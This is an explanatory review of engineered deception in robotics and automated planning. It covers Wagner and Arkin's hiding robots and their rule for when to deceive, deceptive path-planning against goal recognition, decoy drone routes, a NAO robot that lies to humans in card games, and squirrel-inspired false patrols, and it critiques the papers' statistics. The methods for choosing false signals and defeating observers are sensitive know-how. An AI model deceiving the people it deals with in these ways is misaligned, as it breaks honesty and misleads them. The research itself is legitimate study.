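# Deliberately engineered deception in robotics and automated planning

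## What is engineered deception, and how does an observer infer a goal?

A small wheeled robot heads towards the middle one of three hiding places and knocks over the marker on that route. Once past the markers, it changes course and hides in one of the other two. A second robot, searching for the first, takes the fallen marker as a sign of where it went and goes to the middle hiding place.

Wagner and Arkin ran this experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology and describe it in *Acting Deceptively*. It is an example of engineered deception, which is misleading behaviour that a designer specified through a rule, an algorithm or an explicit objective. Since about 2009, researchers have built a range of such systems in robotics and in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. Many of the intended uses are military,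 such as concealing where a convoy is heading, but some are civilian. Wagner and Arkin suggest, for example, that a rescue robot might have to mislead a panicking victim to get their cooperation. Engineered deception differs from emergent deception, which nobody specifies. Emergent deception arises because training or selection rewards its results, as when robots evolved to signal food where there was none.

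### Two definitions of deception

Wagner and Arkin wanted a definition broad enough to cover animals, people and machines, so they took one from Bond and Robinson's work on the evolution of deception: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The communication can be any signal that conveys something untrue, such as muddy tracks leading to a corridor where the robot isn't hiding.

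This definition does not refer to the communicator's intentions. Wagner and Arkin give the example of a grasshopper whose colour and shape resemble rock and moss. A predator mistakes it for rock and moss and moves on, so the grasshopper survives. The grasshopper benefits from a false signal without needing to want the predator to believe anything.

Stricter definitions require an intention to cause a false belief. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, report broad agreement among psychologists that deceiving means fostering or maintaining false beliefs in others. Ettinger and Jehiel, whose definition Wagner and Arkin considered and set aside, describe a deceiver as choosing actions to manipulate beliefs and then exploiting the mistaken inferences. The grasshopper does not meet that definition. American Scientist's *The Origins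 of Lying and Deception in Everyday Life* similarly says that a speaker who does not know a statement is false is not lying, which is one reason deceit in animals is hard to classify. Some engineers also still define deception by belief. Tang, Javed and colleagues (2025), in the control theory paper *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, describe it as exploiting privileged information to induce false beliefs in victims who remain oblivious.

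The choice of definition makes little difference for the hiding robot. It meets Bond and Robinson's definition because it sends a false signal and benefits from it. The stricter definition requires someone to intend the false belief, and the designers clearly did, whether or not the program can intend anything. Liu and colleagues note that computer science had to widen the psychologists' definition, partly to cover machines that have no beliefs.

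Another reason they give for the widening is that deception sometimes benefits the deceived, which fits poorly with Bond and Robinson's definition. A robot that misleads a frightened patient into accepting treatment is a "communicator" that benefits only by finishing its task.

### Deceiver, mark and observer model

In a deception, one agent, the deceiver, tries to mislead another, the mark. Wagner and Arkin break this into five steps. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the mark receives it, interprets it, and lets the interpretation influence what it does next. The deception fails if any step fails. For example, a seeker with no camera won't detect that a marker has fallen, and one that sees the fallen marker but attaches no meaning to it won't change where it searches.

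So the deceiver needs an observer model, a representation of what the mark perceives and how it draws conclusions. Colour camouflage, for example, does not hide anything from a robot that relies on infrared. The model can be implicit. The grasshopper's colouring works only on predators with a certain kind of eyesight, though the grasshopper has no theory of how they see. In a program, the model is usually explicit and can range from a list of the mark's sensors to a formula for the probabilities that the mark assigns.

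Two writers on military strategy, Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, supplied the other distinction that the field relies on. They held that there are only two ways to distort someone's perception of reality: showing the false and hiding the real. When the secret is a destination, showing the false means making a wrong goal look likeliest, and hiding the real means keeping the true goal from standing out among the candidates. (Most papers use "simulation" for showing the false and "dissimulation" for hiding the real, which invites confusion with computer simulations.)

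*Deceptive Path-Planning*, by Masters and Sardina, applied the distinction to routes in 2017. In its example, a convoy escorts an important person to one of five possible destinations while an enemy controller waits to send an assassin ahead. If the convoy succeeds in showing the false, the assassin goes to the wrong place. If it only hides the real, the controller does not know where to send the assassin but may still guess correctly. Masters and Sardina treat showing the false as a special case of hiding the real. A route that makes a wrong goal look likelier than the true one also hides the true one, but a route can hide the true goal without promoting any particular alternative.

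Bond and Robinson's definition fits showing the false better than it fits hiding the real. A convoy that takes a road leading equally well to all five destinations conveys nothing untrue, but it doesn't reveal which one it is heading for. Researchers on deceptive planning, following Whaley and Bell, still count this as deception.

### How an observer infers a goal

To mislead someone about a destination, a planner needs a model of how that person would infer it. In computer science, goal recognition is the task of inferring, from an agent's observed actions, which of several possible goals it is pursuing. Older systems matched the actions against a library of known plans. Ramirez and Geffner instead assumed that a rational agent takes the most efficient route to its goal, or nearly so. For each candidate goal, their method compares the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions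 with the most efficient plan that leaves out at least one of them. A goal is likely if the observed actions fit into an efficient plan for reaching it.

Masters and Sardina found that, for movement through a map, the comparison reduces to a subtraction. Write *s* for the start, *n* for the agent's current place and *g* for a candidate goal, and let *cost* be the length of the cheapest route between two places. Then

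costdif(*s*, *g*, *n*) = cost(*n*, *g*) − cost(*s*, *g*)

This is the cost still to go minus the original cost. The lower the value, the likelier the goal.

Suppose goals A and B each lie 10 steps from the start, and the agent now stands 6 steps from A and 9 from B. The difference for A is 6 − 10 = −4 and for B it is 9 − 10 = −1, so A is the likelier goal. To turn the ranking into probabilities, give each goal a weight of *e* raised to minus its cost difference, and divide by the total:

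P(A) = *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 95%

The subtraction matters because goals start at different distances. If a goal C was 3 steps from the start and is now 5 steps from the agent, the difference is +2, and C gets a probability of about 0.2% because the agent has moved away from it. An observer who used distance alone would pick C, because it is closer to the agent than A or B.

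The exponential weights are an illustrative choice. They determine how confident the observer becomes, while the cost differences determine the order of the goals. Halving the exponents lowers the probability of A from 95% to 82%. Liu and colleagues use the same exponential form, which they describe as common in intention recognition, but apply it to a different measure of how far behaviour departs from the optimum. They also include prior probabilities, whereas Masters and Sardina assume that the observer initially considers all goals equally likely. In the example, an observer who initially thought B ten times as likely as A would still come to favour A, but with a probability of only 67%.

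The formula does not include how the agent reached *n*, because the path already taken adds the same amount to the total for every candidate goal and so cannot change their order. (The order can differ from that of Ramirez and Geffner only where every optimal route has to pass through the observed places.) Since the path taken is not needed, a program can compute the probabilities for every location on a map before the agent moves, and Masters and Sardina compare the result to a heat map.

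All of this describes a naive observer, who assumes that the agent is pursuing its goal efficiently and does not expect deception. This observer also knows all the candidate goals and can see where the agent is. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that the naivety is a simplification, but defend it for one-off or first encounters. They expect that someone who watched the same agent repeatedly would adapt.

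Deceptive planners mostly run goal recognition in reverse. They take a formula that ranks goals by how likely they look and use it to find places where the true goal looks unlikely. If the agent in the example is really going to B, it is showing the false at its present position, because a naive observer gives B a probability of about 5%. Masters and Sardina measure the strength of that deception by the gap in probability between the leading wrong goal and the true one, here about 90 percentage points. If the agent is instead 7 steps from A and 7 from B, each goal gets 50%, and the agent is hiding the real. For this kind of deception they use Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit when two goals are equally likely and about 0.28 bits for the 95-to-5 split.

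### Work before 2009

Game theorists studied deception between rational opponents well before anyone programmed a robot to hide. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, analysed a game in which an attacker chooses between two targets and a defender divides three units between them. The defender can leave a unit uncamouflaged beside the weaker target to make it look well guarded. If the defender controls everything the attacker sees, this doesn't help, because a rational attacker ignores what it sees and chooses either target with equal probability.

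Deception helps the defender only when the attacker's sensors are partly trustworthy. Suppose the sensors detect each hidden unit half the time, so they detect something at a target with two hidden units 75% of the time. If they detect a single displayed unit no more often than that, the attacker does best to strike where they detect nothing. If they detect displayed units more often, the defender can mix honest and deceptive arrangements so that the attacker does no better than by flipping a coin, provided that a two-and-one split still protects the targets well enough. Even then, deception can at most leave a rational attacker as badly off as one with no information.

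Root, De Mot and Feron applied the idea to small reconnaissance drones in *Randomized Path Planning with Deceptive Strategies* (2005). An army scouts a convoy's route before the convoy leaves, and watchers on the ground who see the drones may work out the route and lay an ambush. The algorithm cuts the real route and several deception routes into fragments, assigns them to the drones at random, and shuffles the order and direction in which the drones fly them. It generates many plans and keeps the one in which the time of a sighting correlates least with position along a route. In one ten-second run for two drones, it generated 665,811 candidates, of which 6,279 met the limits on flight time and on spacing between drones. The chosen plan had a correlation of 0.19, where 1 would mean scouting each route in order from start to finish.

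The team then flew a plan on two autonomous helicopters, which tested whether aircraft could follow such paths in real time but not whether an ambusher would guess wrong. In a thesis on the same project, Root (2005) began with two optimisation methods that look for a unique best trajectory, then moved on to the randomised method. Randomising makes sense here because an opponent with the same map could also compute that trajectory.

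In 2006, Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson used pencil and paper to study how people hide a destination, in *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*. They recruited 25 graduate students and dropped two whose responses were illegible. Each sheet showed a starting point and three circles, one of them the target and the other two decoys. On some sheets the students drew the route they would normally take, and on others a route that would not reveal the target to a surveillance system. The normal routes were mostly straight lines. The deceptive ones wandered, and the researchers coded them for 38 features, such as a U-turn, a sudden turn or a straight run to a decoy. Masters and Sardina later described these as 38 strategies, which overstates the variety, since a single drawing could show many of the features at once.

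The most common feature overall was an initial move away from the target, which the coders recorded in 72 to 80% of cases, depending on the layout. Jian and colleagues interpreted this as overcompensation and concluded that movement can reveal an intent to deceive. They compared drawings made under two instructions, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether onlookers could tell the drawings apart. They also acknowledged that some students had drawn obviously suspicious routes, perhaps because they imagined that the surveillance was intermittent.

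Still, the result shows that a route can hide its destination well and yet make it obvious that the traveller has something to hide, which the naive observer doesn't account for. People seem to be aware of this. In a companion study with 33 participants, *Towards deceptive intention* (Jian, Matsuka and colleagues, 2006), most thought it more important to avoid looking suspicious than to deceive.

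## How does a hiding robot decide when and how to mislead a pursuer?

The hiding robot came out of research on trust. According to Arkin's *Robots that Need to Mislead*, the Georgia Tech group had been studying when a robot should trust a human partner, and then applied the same models to the reverse problem, deception. Wagner and Arkin split that problem into two decisions. The robot first decides whether a situation warrants deception, meaning only that deceiving would benefit the robot, and if so, which false signal to send. Wagner and Arkin also raise the separate question of whether a robot ought to deceive, but leave it to wider discussion.

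### When deception pays

Both decisions start from an outcome matrix, a table that lists the actions open to two parties and what each party gains or loses from each pair of actions. Game theorists use the same table, but Wagner and Arkin interpreted it using interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Kelley and Thibaut developed to explain how people adjust their behaviour to what they stand to gain or lose in a situation.

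The theory describes each matrix by four numbers, of which two matter here. Interdependence (α) measures how much one party's outcomes depend on what the other does, from 0 to 1. Correspondence (β) measures how much the two parties' interests agree, from −1, where one gains exactly what the other loses, to 1, where they gain and lose together.

*Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction* (Wagner and Arkin, 2008) describes a human and a robot at a toxic spill, each choosing between rescuing victims and clearing hazards. If the two jobs don't interfere, the robot might get an outcome of 5 for clearing hazards and 1 for rescuing victims, whatever the human does. Its outcome depends only on its own choice, so α is 0. If the victims need cleaning before anyone can move them, the robot achieves nothing unless the human coordinates with it, so α is high.

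The calculation uses three differences for each party. Let *B* be the difference that the party's own choice makes to its average outcome, *P* the difference that the other party's choice makes, and *J* the difference between choosing matching actions and choosing unlike ones. Then

α = (*P*² + *J*²) / (*B*² + *P*² + *J*²)

β = 2(*B*₁*P*₂ + *P*₁*B*₂ + *J*₁*J*₂) / (*B*₁² + *P*₁² + *J*₁² + *B*₂² + *P*₂² + *J*₂²)

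where the subscripts mark the two parties, and α uses the deceiver's own values. In the formula for β, the term *B*₁*P*₂ multiplies what the first party's choice does for itself by what it does for the second party. The product is positive if the choice helps both or harms both, and negative if it helps one at the other's expense.

In a game of hide-and-seek with two corridors, the seeker gets 10 for finding the hider and −10 for missing, and the hider gets the reverse. Neither corridor is better in itself, so *B* and *P* are 0 for both players. The outcome depends only on whether they choose the same corridor, which makes *J* equal to 20 for the seeker and −20 for the hider. So α = 400/400 = 1, meaning the hider depends entirely on what the seeker does, and β = 2(−400)/800 = −1, meaning their interests are completely opposed.

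Wagner and Arkin expect deception to be worthwhile when the robot depends on the other party's actions and their interests conflict. They derive these conditions from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. They argue that a false communication implies a conflict of interest, because two parties who wanted the same thing could both gain from a true one. The benefit implies dependence, because a robot gains nothing by misleading someone whose actions don't affect it. Their rule, first published in 2009, is that a situation warrants deception if α, which measures dependence, is above one threshold and β, which measures how far the parties' interests align, is below another. In the 2011 paper the thresholds are 0.49 and −0.33. Meeting both is necessary but not sufficient, because the robot also needs a false signal that it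 can send.

Wagner and Arkin tried the rule on five standard situations. In the table below, each party chooses between a first action (cooperating, or playing safe) and a second action (not cooperating, or taking a risk). The situations are symmetrical, so one set of outcomes describes both parties.

| Situation | Both choose the first | You first, other second | You second, other first | Both choose the second | α | β | Printed verdict |
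|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

The first four verdicts agree with common sense. Teammates seldom deceive each other, while poker players do it constantly. Lending a friend money, the example given of a trust situation, goes best if both sides are honest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but benefits if the other cooperates, so each has a reason to mislead.

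Chicken is the exception because its printed verdict is "Yes/No", while Trust, which has the same coordinates, gets "No". The coordinates are correct. In both situations, *B* is 0 and *P* is 8. Only *J* differs, which is 4 in Trust, where matching the other party is beneficial, and −4 in Chicken, where it isn't. The formula for α squares *J*, and the formula for β multiplies one party's *J* by the other's, so the minus signs cancel. The rule therefore returns "no" for both, since 0.2 is not below −0.33.

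The "Yes" comes from the authors' commentary, which explains that Chicken warrants deception if the risky action is worth much more than the safe one. That can happen, but if the other three outcomes stay as printed, the prize would have to rise from 12 to about 135. Changing several outcomes at once works better. For example, a game of Chicken with outcomes of 6, 1, 12 and 0, in the order of the table, has a β of −0.333 and just qualifies for deception.

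So the result can depend on exact values, which is a problem for a robot that has to estimate them. In their earlier paper, Wagner and Arkin had argued that the exact numbers in a matrix often matter less than their order, since a robot mainly needs to know which action is best. That doesn't hold for a rule with thresholds. The thresholds are also a matter of choice. Wagner and Arkin call them specific to the application, and the threshold of 0.49 is just under the α of 0.5 in the competitive situation. If the threshold were 0.5, the rule would not call for bluffing at poker. Wagner and Arkin present the table as preliminary support for the idea that their rule identifies the situations in which people deceive, and say that confirming it would take psychological experiments.

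To measure how much a robot would gain from the rule, they generated 1,000 two-by-two matrices of random numbers and had two simulated agents play each one. In the control condition, each agent chose the action that maximised its own outcome. In the other two conditions, the deceiver applied the rule. When the rule called for deception, the mark chose from a falsified matrix every time in one condition and 80% of the time in the other. The rule called for deception in 191 of the matrices. The deceiver's average outcome was significantly higher in both deceptive conditions than in the control (*p* < 0.01), and the whole gain came from those 191 games.

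Deception in the test succeeded at a preset rate of 100% or 80%, because the program gave the mark the false matrix directly. The test shows that deception is useful when it usually works and has no drawbacks. It is weaker evidence that the rule chooses the right occasions, since no agent in the test deceived under any other rule. An agent that deceived in all 1,000 games, with guaranteed success, could have done at least as well, because being able to steer the mark never leaves the deceiver worse off. Holding back would make sense only if deception had some drawback, such as losing the other party's trust, and the matrices didn't include one. The 19.1% figure also doesn't show how often a working robot would meet such situations, because it follows from the thresholds and the random numbers (with normally distributed outcomes, the expected share is about 21%).

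### Choosing a false signal

Suppose the rule has returned "yes" and the robot has chosen to hide in the left of two corridors. Wagner and Arkin use the term "true matrix" for the table of outcomes that would follow without any false signal. In this table, the seeker gets 10 for searching left and −10 for searching right. Only the hider knows this. It needs the seeker to choose using a different table, the "induced matrix", in which the right corridor looks better.

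The program first calculates a target induced matrix. It finds the seeker's action that would be worst for the hider, here searching left, and subtracts a constant from the seeker's outcome for that action. It adds a constant to the seeker's outcome for every other action. With both constants at 20, the value of searching left falls from 10 to −10 and the value of searching right rises from −10 to 10, which reverses the seeker's choice.

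This matrix is only a target, because the robot can't edit the seeker's beliefs directly. It can leave tracks, make a noise or set out a source of heat. From a finite list of such false signals, the program predicts the matrix each would produce in the seeker and chooses the signal whose matrix is closest to the target. Larger constants make the target more persuasive, but if they are too large, no signal on the list can produce it. The match is usually inexact anyway. With three corridors, the calculation raises the value of both empty ones to 10, but a single trail can lead to only one of them.

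Wagner and Arkin first measured how close two matrices were by the straight-line distance between their sets of outcomes, but this gave equal weight to every entry, including those that would not affect where the seeker went. They then averaged the outcomes for each of the seeker's actions and compared the averages, which is a better guide to whether two matrices would lead to the same search.

Finally, the program predicts how a signal will change the seeker's estimate of where the hider is. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability attached to each influence. The hidden variable is the hider's position, which influences the heat, sound and tracks that a seeker might detect. Given any combination of these, standard inference methods calculate the probability that the hider is in each corridor.

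In the paper's worked example, all three signs are in the right-hand corridor. The network gives a 93.1% probability that the hider is in that corridor and 3.45% for each of the other two. The paper doesn't print the underlying probabilities, but these results would follow if each sign were three times as likely to be in the hider's corridor as in either of the others. Three signs together would then favour the right by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 over each alternative, and 27/29 is 93.1%. On the same assumption, one sign would give 60% and two would give 82%.

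The program multiplies these probabilities by the outcomes to get the seeker's revised matrix. Searching the right-hand corridor is now worth 0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10 = 8.6 to the seeker on average, and searching either of the others is worth −9.3. If the hider is really on the left, this is a good signal to send, provided the tracks appear before the seeker chooses a corridor.

Wagner and Arkin say that predicting the effect of a signal is arguably the hardest step in deception between people, because it can lead to an endless regress. The hider knows that the tracks are fake, the seeker may know that the hider would fake them, the hider may know that too, and so on. Their program stops at the first stage. The network represents a naive seeker that treats every sign as a natural result of where the hider went.

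### Simulated seekers with different sensors

Wagner and Arkin's main claim is that a deceiver does better the more it knows about the mark. They tested this in a computer simulation of hide-and-seek with three corridors. The hider chose a corridor at random and left a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks. The seeker could search only one corridor.

There were eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision sensors, including none. Before hiding, the hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions, one about each sensor, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The questions took the place of observation, since a real robot would have to look for signs such as a camera on its pursuer.

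The hider escaped in 78% of runs with no questions and in 95% when fully informed by three. It could not have done much better, because a seeker with no sensors picks a corridor at random and misses two times in three, whatever the hider does. If the deception always worked on the other seven types, the overall escape rate would be (7 + ⅔)/8, or about 96%.

A seeker that always guessed would miss 67% of the time. A hider that doesn't know the seeker's sensors should beat this, because each of the three signals is detectable by half of the seeker types. If the signal fooled every seeker that could detect it and the rest guessed, seekers would miss 83% of the time, somewhat above the 78% observed. Knowing the sensors therefore helped mainly by keeping the hider from leaving signals the seeker couldn't detect, such as tracks for a seeker that couldn't see.

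The size of the experiment is unclear. The paper reports thirty runs for each number of questions, with confidence intervals of ±5, ±5, ±4 and ±3 percentage points. Thirty runs would give much wider intervals, about ±15 points at a success rate of 78% and ±8 at 95%. About 240 runs would give intervals of ±5 and ±3. Thirty runs for each of the eight seeker types would make 240, although in the listed procedure the program selects the type at random. The reported significance also fits 240 runs better, since a rise from 78% to 95% is significant at the 1% level with 240 runs in each condition but not with 30.

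Seekers with no sensors missed the hider in about 66% of runs, as chance would predict, and seekers with one sensor missed it significantly more often. Adding a second sensor made no significant difference. Seekers with sensors were easier to fool because their sensors could detect only the false signal.

In Hespanha and colleagues' game, a rational attacker ignores what it sees and guesses when its opponent controls all of that information. A seeker that did the same here would have limited the hider to a 67% success rate, whatever the hider knew about the seeker's sensors. Any success above that rate depends on the seeker trusting its sensors.

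### The robots and the markers

The physical experiment, in which the hider leaves a false trail of fallen markers, added the difficulties of real driving. Wagner and Arkin used two WowWee Rovios, small robots with a webcam on an extendable neck. The markers were blue, red and green, and a robot would typically knock over one or more on its way to a hiding place.

Each robot first had to learn what the markers meant, so the hider and the seeker separately drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. The table gives the proportion of trips on which each marker fell.

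| Destination | Hider's trips: blue | Red | Green | Seeker's trips: blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Centre | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

If the red marker is down and the other two are standing, one can infer where the hider went by multiplying the probabilities of the three observations for each destination. The seeker's figures give 0.3 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.03 for the left and 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the centre. The product for the right is 0 because the seeker never hit the red marker on its way there. Dividing each product by the total of 0.48 gives 6% for the left, 94% for the centre and 0% for the right.

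The paper presents these probabilities as the hider's expectation, but the hider's own figures give products of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.072, or about 9%, 85% and 6%. The mismatch doesn't affect the choice of signal, since the centre is well ahead either way. It does show how much the probabilities depend on just ten trips. The seeker's figures rule out the right-hand place completely, although the hider knocked over the red marker on one of its ten trips there.

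A fallen red marker is a good false signal when the hider is going left or right, so the hider sets off for the centre first. Georgia Tech's September 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, introduced the work with a robot hiding from an enemy soldier and quoted Arkin as saying that the algorithms let a robot determine "whether it should deceive a human or other intelligent machine". But in the experiments, the target of the deception was always another robot, real or simulated.

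The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures came from the hider's driving errors. Twice it missed all the markers when it meant to knock over the red one, and three times it accidentally knocked over one that gave away its real position. In two other trials it produced the wrong signal but escaped by luck. In the remaining 13 it produced the intended signal, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time.

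Even when the hider missed every marker, the seeker could infer something about where it had gone. The seeker's figures made the right-hand destination the most likely in that case, at 53%. This would explain the two failures in which no marker fell if the hider was on the right in both trials.

The hider's 15 escapes out of 20 don't show that the false trail worked better than giving the seeker no information. A seeker that ignored the markers and searched at random would miss the hider two times in three, or about 13 times in 20, and would miss it 15 times or more with a probability of about 0.30. Against a seeker that follows trails, however, the false trail did far better than an honest one would have. If the two sets of learned figures are combined and the markers are treated as independent, as they are in the network, a seeker reading the markers would find a hider that left an honest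 trail about 87% of the time. That hider would escape only two or three times in 20.

The trials mainly tested whether a cheap robot could hit the right markers and recognise them by colour, which the hider managed in 13 out of 20. The seeker missed the hider in all 13, which would happen only about 0.5% of the time if it were guessing. But the program sent the seeker to whichever place its own figures made most likely, so a correctly executed signal was almost bound to work.

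These trials also did not test the decision about when to deceive, only the decision about how. Every trial was a game of hide-and-seek, with α at 1 and β at −1, so the hider was never in a situation where it should have been honest. The evidence on when to deceive comes from tables of numbers.

### One game against a trusting seeker

Wagner and Arkin acknowledge simplifying the problem to keep it manageable. They made every game one-shot, so that neither side could revise its model of the other after a round and the experiment would not become a contest between two learning programs. They also left out any comparison with a control algorithm, reasoning that beating one might show only that the control was weak. Their concern was reasonable, but comparisons with random search and an honest trail require no rival algorithm, and they make the results interpretable.

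The mark did not model the deceiver or estimate how likely a trail was to be false, so it had no basis for distrusting one. The hiding robot learned which markers fell on which route, but Wagner and Arkin supplied the deceptive acts, in which it drove towards one place and then turned off to another. They say that how a robot might learn to act deceitfully remains an open question. They also assume that the robot can obtain an accurate outcome matrix, relying on Wagner's earlier method of building one through repeated interaction.

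Arkin later wrote that sustaining a deception for longer would require far more sophisticated models of the mark. Researchers have since studied how well a false trail works against a seeker that expects one or has fallen for one before.

### From false trails to false statements

Wagner later applied the same framework to speech in *Lies and Deception*, which classifies lies, meaning knowingly false statements, by who gains from them. A bluff benefits the liar at the other person's expense. A white lie benefits the other person and makes little or no difference to the liar, and a polite lie benefits both. Each type has its own kind of outcome matrix. Camouflage is deceptive but isn't a lie, because it makes no statement.

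The framework now included the robot's disposition, represented as a change to the matrix before the robot chooses. An egoistic robot leaves its outcomes as they are, while an altruistic one replaces them with its partner's. Other dispositions, such as fairness or vengefulness, change the matrix in other ways.

Wagner tested the first two on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a card-guessing game. The robot looked at a playing card, the human guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot said whether the guess was right without showing the card. The human gained 10 points if the robot said the guess was right and lost 10 if it said the guess was wrong. The robot received the same score as the human in the cooperative version and the opposite score in the competitive version. Each combination of game and disposition ran for 20 rounds, and a coin toss decided the human's guess.

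| Game and disposition | Lied when the guess was right | Lied when the guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, altruistic | 0% | 100% |
| Cooperative, egoistic | 0% | 100% |
| Competitive, altruistic | 0% | 100% |
| Competitive, egoistic | 100% | 0% |

The egoistic robot in the competitive game always told the human the guess was wrong, and the other three always said it was right. The program had no representation of lying. It chose whichever announcement had the higher value in its matrix, and sometimes that announcement was false. Wagner takes this as evidence that a robot can lie without an explicit concept of a lie. The results are all 0% or 100% because they follow directly from the payoffs. They confirm that the robot calculated correctly, but they don't measure whether anyone believed it.

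One entry in the results looks like a mistake. For the altruistic robot in the competitive game, the paper lists an average of −10 points for the human and 10 for the robot. But that robot always told the human that the guess was right, and under the rules that answer gives the human 10 points and takes 10 from the robot.

The cooperative card game also exposes a gap in the earlier rule about when to deceive. The rule excludes deception between parties with the same interests, on the assumption that a true signal would serve them both. The robot and the human have identical interests in this game (α and β both equal 1), so the rule would return "no". Yet the robot lied every time the human guessed wrong, and both gained, because the points depend on what the human believes about the card and not on the card itself. The rule could fail in the same way for a rescue robot that calms a panicking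 victim with a comforting falsehood, since the robot and the victim also want the same thing.

In a second game the human could challenge the robot. If the human exposed a lie, the human gained a bonus of 20 points and the robot lost 20. If the challenge was mistaken, the human lost 20 and the robot's gain rose to 30. The human already knew the card and always guessed correctly, so in every round the robot had to choose between admitting the guess was right and lying. Players in an orange prisoner's uniform challenged the robot 80% of the time, while those in a doctor's green uniform did so 20% of the time.

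Wagner compared three versions of the robot over 24 rounds, six with each of four people. The first assumed that everyone would challenge half the time. The second estimated each person's tendency to challenge during play but started afresh with every new person. The third also learned to associate that tendency with the colour of a person's uniform, a simple kind of stereotype, so it could start with an estimate for someone new.

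| What the robot learned | Lied to frequent challengers | Lied to rare challengers | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | −240 |
| Each person's tendency | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Each person's tendency and the uniform's | 25% | 92% | −160 |

All the scores are negative because the human never guessed wrong. The ranking supports the claim from the hide-and-seek simulation that knowing more about the mark helps the deceiver, and here the knowledge also helped the robot decide when to be honest. But with only 12 rounds against each kind of player, the drop from 50% to 25% is a difference of three lies, and Wagner describes the tests as proofs of concept with somewhat contrived situations. The robot could learn from one round to the next, but the people challenged it on a schedule set in advance, so catching it in a lie did not make them more likely to challenge it again.

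## What did robot designers take from squirrels and birds?

*Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (Shim and Arkin, 2012) borrows a trick from squirrels. When a rival comes near, the robot stops visiting its stores and goes to places where it has stored nothing. Its program does not predict how the rival's beliefs will change, as Wagner and Arkin's earlier hiding robot, from the same laboratory, does for a seeker before sending a false signal.

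### What the squirrels do

Grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time across home ranges of up to seven acres, too large an area to guard. *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) reports estimates that some squirrels lose up to a quarter of their stored food to other squirrels.

Shim and Arkin based their program on a 2008 study by the biologist Michael Steele and colleagues. As Shim and Arkin summarize it, a tree squirrel patrols its caches, or hidden stores, but visits several empty ones if a possible thief is nearby. Newman, who quotes Steele and his co-author Sylvia Halkin, instead describes a squirrel that keeps the nut in its teeth while it digs a hole and covers it up empty, sometimes several times before it buries the nut. Squirrels in Pennsylvania usually did this before the real burial, while those in Connecticut usually covered an empty spot afterwards. Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels*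 also describes fake burials, and neither article mentions patrols of empty caches. So the robot copies the idea of drawing attention to an empty place, but probably not the act the biologists observed.

The study included 500 observational trials, according to Northern Woodlands. According to press figures quoted on a question-and-answer page, *Do Eastern grey squirrels pretend to bury nuts in the ground?*, squirrels faked burials 13% of the time at one site and 22% at the other. They did so more often in autumn and when other squirrels were within 20 metres. To test whether the trick worked, Steele had people watch squirrels bury acorns and then try to retrieve them. When the squirrel had faked burials, the searchers found only one acorn in ten and took more than twice as long to find it as they did after a simple burial. After people raided their stores, squirrels tended to switch to fake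 burials, choose awkward hiding places or eat the nuts on the spot.

This is fairly good evidence of deception in Bond and Robinson's broad sense. The main gap is that the thieves were people, who searched where they had seen a squirrel dig. If squirrels find each other's nuts mostly by means other than watching, a fake burial would protect the nuts less.

It is also unclear how much the behaviour depends on an audience. Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014), in *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, gave series of 15 nuts to 23 fox squirrels on the Berkeley campus and counted "incomplete caches", holes that a squirrel dug and abandoned before burying the nut elsewhere. The squirrels averaged about two per burial. They dug more in summer and for hazelnuts, but Delgado and colleagues report no effect from the presence of other squirrels. They add that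 earlier studies of onlookers had conflicting results, and that one found no effect on digging in grey squirrels. A squirrel might abandon a hole because the spot is poor, but that wouldn't explain why it would cover the hole.

The evidence is weaker for stricter definitions of deception, which require an intention to cause a false belief. Hopewell (2008), in *Influences on the food-storing behaviour of the grey squirrel*, found that squirrels adjusted flexibly when others were present, but that responses to observable cues could explain the results without any higher cognitive skill. d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, write that intentional deception has rarely been documented outside primates and corvids (the crow family).

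### The squirrel robot's rules

Shim and Arkin wrote their program as a finite-state machine. The robot is always in one of a fixed set of states, each with its own behaviour, and specified events called triggers move it from one state to another.

| State | What the robot does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Forage | Wanders until it sees a yellow food item, then picks it up | It has an item |
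| Cache | Chooses a store according to preset probabilities and drops the item there | It goes back to foraging, or starts patrolling once any store holds enough |
| True patrol | Drives between its stores and waits at each | It detects a competitor |
| False patrol | Drives between empty places and waits at each | It no longer detects the competitor |

During a true patrol, the robot chooses its next stop at random but favours the fuller stores. If it is at store *i*, the probability that it goes next to store *j* is

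*P*(*i* → *j*) = items at *j* / total items at all stores except *i*

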